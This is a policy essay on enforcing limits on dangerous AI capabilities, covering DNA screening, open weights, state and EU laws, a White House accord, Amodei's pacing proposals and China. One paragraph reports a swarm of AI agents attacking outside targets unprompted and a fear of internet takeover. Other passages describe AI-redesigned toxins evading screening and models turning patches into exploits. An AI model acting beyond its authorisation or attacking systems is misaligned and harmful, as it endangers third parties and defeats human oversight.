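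Screening of DNA orders is currently unreliable. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus under simple disguises, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. AI design tools can also rewrite a toxin so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles the known threats that screening software checks for. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that the software missed many such designs. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

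The remaining weakness is mostly incentives. Screening costs money and can delay an order, and a company that screens may lose customers to one that doesn't. In 2024 the White House issued a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but it didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Screening is much easier to make compulsory than controls on model weights, since there are few firms, the product is physical and the burden on honest customers is small. Screening does nothing about hacking, which doesn't need such a supplier.

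### What a few months are worth

If open models will eventually match today's best hosted ones, why bother to restrict the hosted ones? AISI answers that the gap gives defenders time to prepare. Let L be the lag in months before an ability reaches open models, and T the number of months that defenders need after the ability first appears. Then, if T is longer than L,

months exposed = T − L

Suppose hospitals need a year to replace their weakest systems. With a lag of four months they are exposed for eight months, and with a lag of seven they are exposed for five. Each extra month of lag removes a month of exposure until the lag reaches a year, after which more delay adds nothing by this measure. New abilities keep appearing, and the benefit recurs for each one.

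The argument fails if defenders don't use the time. A hospital that does nothing for seven months faces the same attack later, and that delay has some value, but much less than time spent preparing. The argument also fails if the people who need to prepare can't use the stronger hosted models during the gap, which can happen because strict classifiers often block the requests that defenders make.

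Publishing a security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's public source code before users receive them in an update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Delaying future models would not prevent these attacks, because GLM-5.3 is already public. Mozilla would have to get updates to users faster.

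In biology T may be years, because vaccines and better ventilation are slow to arrive, so a lag of several months covers little of it. The delay still matters if newer models would give novices a significant advantage in the laboratory, which mid-2025 models did not. And where a single success could do most of the harm, delaying the first serious attempt even briefly is very valuable.

Enforcement accounts for only part of the lag, however. Open developers would trail anyway because they have fewer chips and less money. The fair test of a policy is how many months it adds to the lag, and nobody has estimated this for most of the measures above.

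### The case for publishing weights

People have good reasons to publish and use open models. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone, as Anthropic's business customers were asking to do when they objected to its storage rules. Users can adapt a model to a specialised job. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, whereas every Fable 5 customer lost access for more than two weeks in June 2026 after the US government's order. AISI itself needs open weights for some of its safety research. Cheap open models also limit what a few large companies can charge and forbid.

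Some argue that open models also improve security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about different victims, since a technology company with good engineers can use the model for defence, while a small hospital mostly faces new attackers.

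For nearly all models these benefits outweigh the risk, since most of what an open model can do isn't dangerous. The hard cases are the few that would be the first open models with a dangerous capability, and American law could apply to only some of those. If Congress had banned the release of strong open weights this autumn, the ban would have stopped Amazon's Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of Ergo, would still be available to download. Such a ban would give defenders more time only when an American company was about to publish something better than the Chinese developers already had.

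## Who would demand and pay for lasting enforcement on dangerous AI capabilities?

An AI company loses money or time when it vets customers, tests a model for longer or delays its release. Three American states and the European Union have new laws that impose some of these burdens on the largest developers, and six companies have recently made promises to President Trump.

| | Starts | What a large developer must do | Who enforces it | Who pays to run it | Largest penalty |
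|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Attorney general | Taxpayers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register, publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general | Developers, through fees | $1 million, then $3 million |
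| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same as New York, plus whistleblower protection and, from 2028, a yearly outside audit | Attorney general | Developers, through fees | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | European Commission | Taxpayers | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
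| White House accord | September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | The companies | None |

The state laws don't limit a model's capabilities. A company writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risk and breaks the law if it ignores the plan or misleads people about it. To prove a violation, an attorney general needs evidence from inside the company, which employees may be more willing to provide in California and Illinois, where the laws protect whistleblowers. Illinois also requires an audit, and California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

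The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw it, but it could not fine developers until August 2026.

The American fines are small. A $3 million penalty is 0.006 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion. In Becker's terms, the American fines alone would deter little even if they were certain, though a company preparing to sell shares may fear the publicity more.

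New York's funding for enforcement looks more durable than its fines. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the office charges developers for the cost of overseeing them, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that Illinois developers will pay similar charges. Legislators therefore don't have to find the money each year, as they would for the FTC's work on intimate images. But New York's office will depend on fees from a handful of companies that can all lobby against it.

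Congress could end all three state regimes. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of varying state laws. An order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has asked Congress to override them without creating any new regulator, according to the summary *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Congress did much the same to state spam laws in 2003. But the December order exempted child safety laws from its proposed override, which shows how much political protection sympathetic victims provide.

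### Promises to the president

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee them all. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems unprompted.

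In December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and, judging by their disclosures, kept them unevenly.

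Companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, as Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board, funded by fees on listed companies, to inspect those companies' auditors. Nobody inspects AI auditors yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same gap in OpenAI's published plan for governing frontier AI. The plan relies on evaluators who could not block a release and on institutions that mostly don't exist.

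### Who is asking for rules

Some of the demand comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Employers have reason to listen to the signatories, because skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor. But many of these employees own shares that gain value from fast progress, and an open letter provides no staff to monitor whether companies keep complying.

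Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI is increasingly building its own successors. The second is that this summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, that nobody had told them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

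In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
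- The government could block training that it judged too risky.

States could still pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic had already proposed penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, Quartz (2026) reported in June.

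Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot had encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. These cases have identifiable victims with families, but they concern harm to a chatbot's own users and would do little to stop a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack.

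In the suit that does concern dangerous capabilities, the plaintiffs may struggle to show a loss. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models, citing the companies' own warnings about the danger. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Since 2004, private parties have been able to use that law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. An organisation can sometimes qualify by showing that it diverted staff and money to deal with the problem, but that is hard to show for a disaster that hasn't happened.

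The public mostly supports regulation. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. But agreeing with a pollster is easy and doesn't show that anyone would change their vote. Data centre construction is the AI issue that has changed campaigns, and Newsweek describes it as causing a nationwide backlash, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). People who live near a data centre know that it affects them and whom to blame for it.

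### The objections

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when established companies shape rules to suit themselves, usually by making life harder for smaller rivals. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a speed limit, which would tend to preserve its position at or near the top of the industry as it prepares to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

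Parts of the plan don't fit the accusation of regulatory capture. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a weak federal law that overrides state laws and protects it from lawsuits, and Amodei asked for neither the override nor the protection. The state laws also place their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. The accusation is more plausible for the speed limit than for the audits or the liability rules, so legislators could adopt the audits and liability rules without the speed limit.

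Critics who want more regulation distrust Amodei too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company winning the race decide how to slow it. Mowshowitz supports keeping state laws and liability but thinks even Anthropic's idea of good practice is badly inadequate.

Developers of open models have a different objection, that rules making a company monitor its users or withdraw a model could amount to a ban on publishing weights. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 after Meta, OpenAI and many open-source developers opposed it. A less strict bill, SB 53, which relies on disclosure, passed the next year. The EU compromised by excusing open models from some paperwork while keeping the safety duties for the most powerful ones.

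### What the older regimes have

Supporters of safeguards against a biological attack can't point to identifiable victims, as supporters of CSAM hotlines can. Victims may not be visible even after actual incidents, because California's first annual report on them, due in 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to ZwillGen. The report will also be hard to interpret, because the number of reports will depend on how carefully companies look, as it does for CSAM.

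Dangerous AI capabilities have no equivalent of NCMEC, whose staff depend on the problem for their jobs. The British and American government institutes test models but can't punish anyone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, can lose its access at any company that lets it in voluntarily. New York's office has the best prospects, because it will have its own income and can write rules. If Illinois keeps its audits, auditing firms will also have a commercial interest in defending them, as anti-piracy contractors do with takedown notices. That would help the audits last whether or not they were effective.

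The third gap is moral, because few people think it is wrong to build a model that understands viruses, though nearly everyone condemns using a disease as a weapon. Even condemning the weapons isn't enough. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an organisation with hundreds of staff, whose inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023.

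Chemical stockpiles are easier to count than germs, which explains part of the difference in enforcement between chemical and biological weapons. Commercial resistance explains some of the rest. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on biological weapons inspections, partly because inspections might expose companies' secrets. AI companies could raise the same objection to evaluators who work inside them.

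### Would a disaster change this?

Disasters have often produced rules that lasted, though some of the rules weakened within a decade.

| Disaster | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A poisonous medicine kills more than 100 Americans, 1937 | Companies must show that drugs are safe before selling them (1938) | Still in force, and stricter |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Nuclear companies create a body to inspect one another's plants | Still operating |
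| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Higher liability and double hulls for tankers (1990) | Still in force |
| Anthrax letters kill five, 2001 | Laboratories must register dangerous pathogens, and staff need FBI checks (2002) | Still in force |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Stricter supervision of banks (2010) | Congress exempted many mid-sized banks in 2018 |
| Deepwater Horizon explosion kills 11, 2010 | Stricter rules for offshore wells (2016) | Loosened in 2019, partly restored in 2023 |

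These cases are all famous, and famous disasters are more likely to have led to laws. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the records of about 147 million Americans, but Congress still hasn't passed a general data security law. The political scientist Thomas Birkland argued in *After Disaster* (1997) that events change policy most when an organised group is ready to use them. Congress had debated oil spill liability for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

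A serious AI incident would therefore probably speed up proposals that already exist. Congress could copy Amodei's five elements and the Illinois audits, or it could adopt the White House's plan to override the states without creating a new regulator. The rules would last longer if they required companies to get an agency's approval, as drug law does, because companies would then build their business around that approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their products.

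The OpenAI incident this summer, a near miss, led to the accord and to Amodei's essays, but to no federal law. Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, also led to self-regulation, and the inspection body that nuclear companies set up has lasted for 47 years. Each company knew that one more accident anywhere could close everybody's plants. A federal regulator backed the inspectors, and insurers charged higher premiums to plants with poor ratings. Amodei makes the same argument about shared risk when he urges every AI company to act as if the incident had happened to it. The accord has no regulator backing it and no provisions on insurance.

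The anthrax rules come closest to a rule about dangerous capabilities, since they restrict who may hold something that also has good uses. They have lasted more than 20 years with the FBI's backing. But the FBI concluded that the letters came from a government scientist with authorised access, and a background check might well have cleared him. Some scientists outside the government doubted the evidence against him.

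If the next disaster involved a downloaded Chinese model, the public would still demand action, but Congress could act only against American companies and people on American soil. The companies easiest to regulate would then bear the consequences of an attack that their own safeguards might have stopped.

### Rivalry with China

Opponents of limits often argue that China would overtake a slower United States. The US lead is short enough to make this a serious objection. By Raschka's measure, the best open model, which was Chinese, was 93 days behind the public frontier in early December. A wait of 60 to 90 days before each big step could use up most of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down too.

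The comparison is rough. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese developers partly learn from American models, so a slowdown in one country would slow the other somewhat. Amodei also wants to protect the lead by other means, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this, all aimed at chips and chipmaking equipment.

Rivalry also gives some kinds of enforcement a powerful sponsor. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that set the accord's deadlines. Security agencies have permanent staff and large budgets, and they don't need a victim to come forward. Their record is mixed, since they couldn't save the controls on encryption in the late 1990s, but they had no comparable rival to point to then.

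These agencies, however, have their own aims. They have good reason to stop foreigners from stealing models or using them for attacks, which is why the government could bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 within three days of its release. They also want powerful AI for themselves. A June 2026 memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). National-security agencies would probably sustain secrecy and access controls for decades but do much less to support a rule that slowed American developers.

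Washington and Beijing have at least begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement confirming this.

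The Cold War shows that rivals can go further. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. Within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty, still in force, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to detect them. A training run inside a data centre is also hard to observe from abroad, so an agreement to slow AI development would need inspectors or monitoring equipment that both governments accepted.
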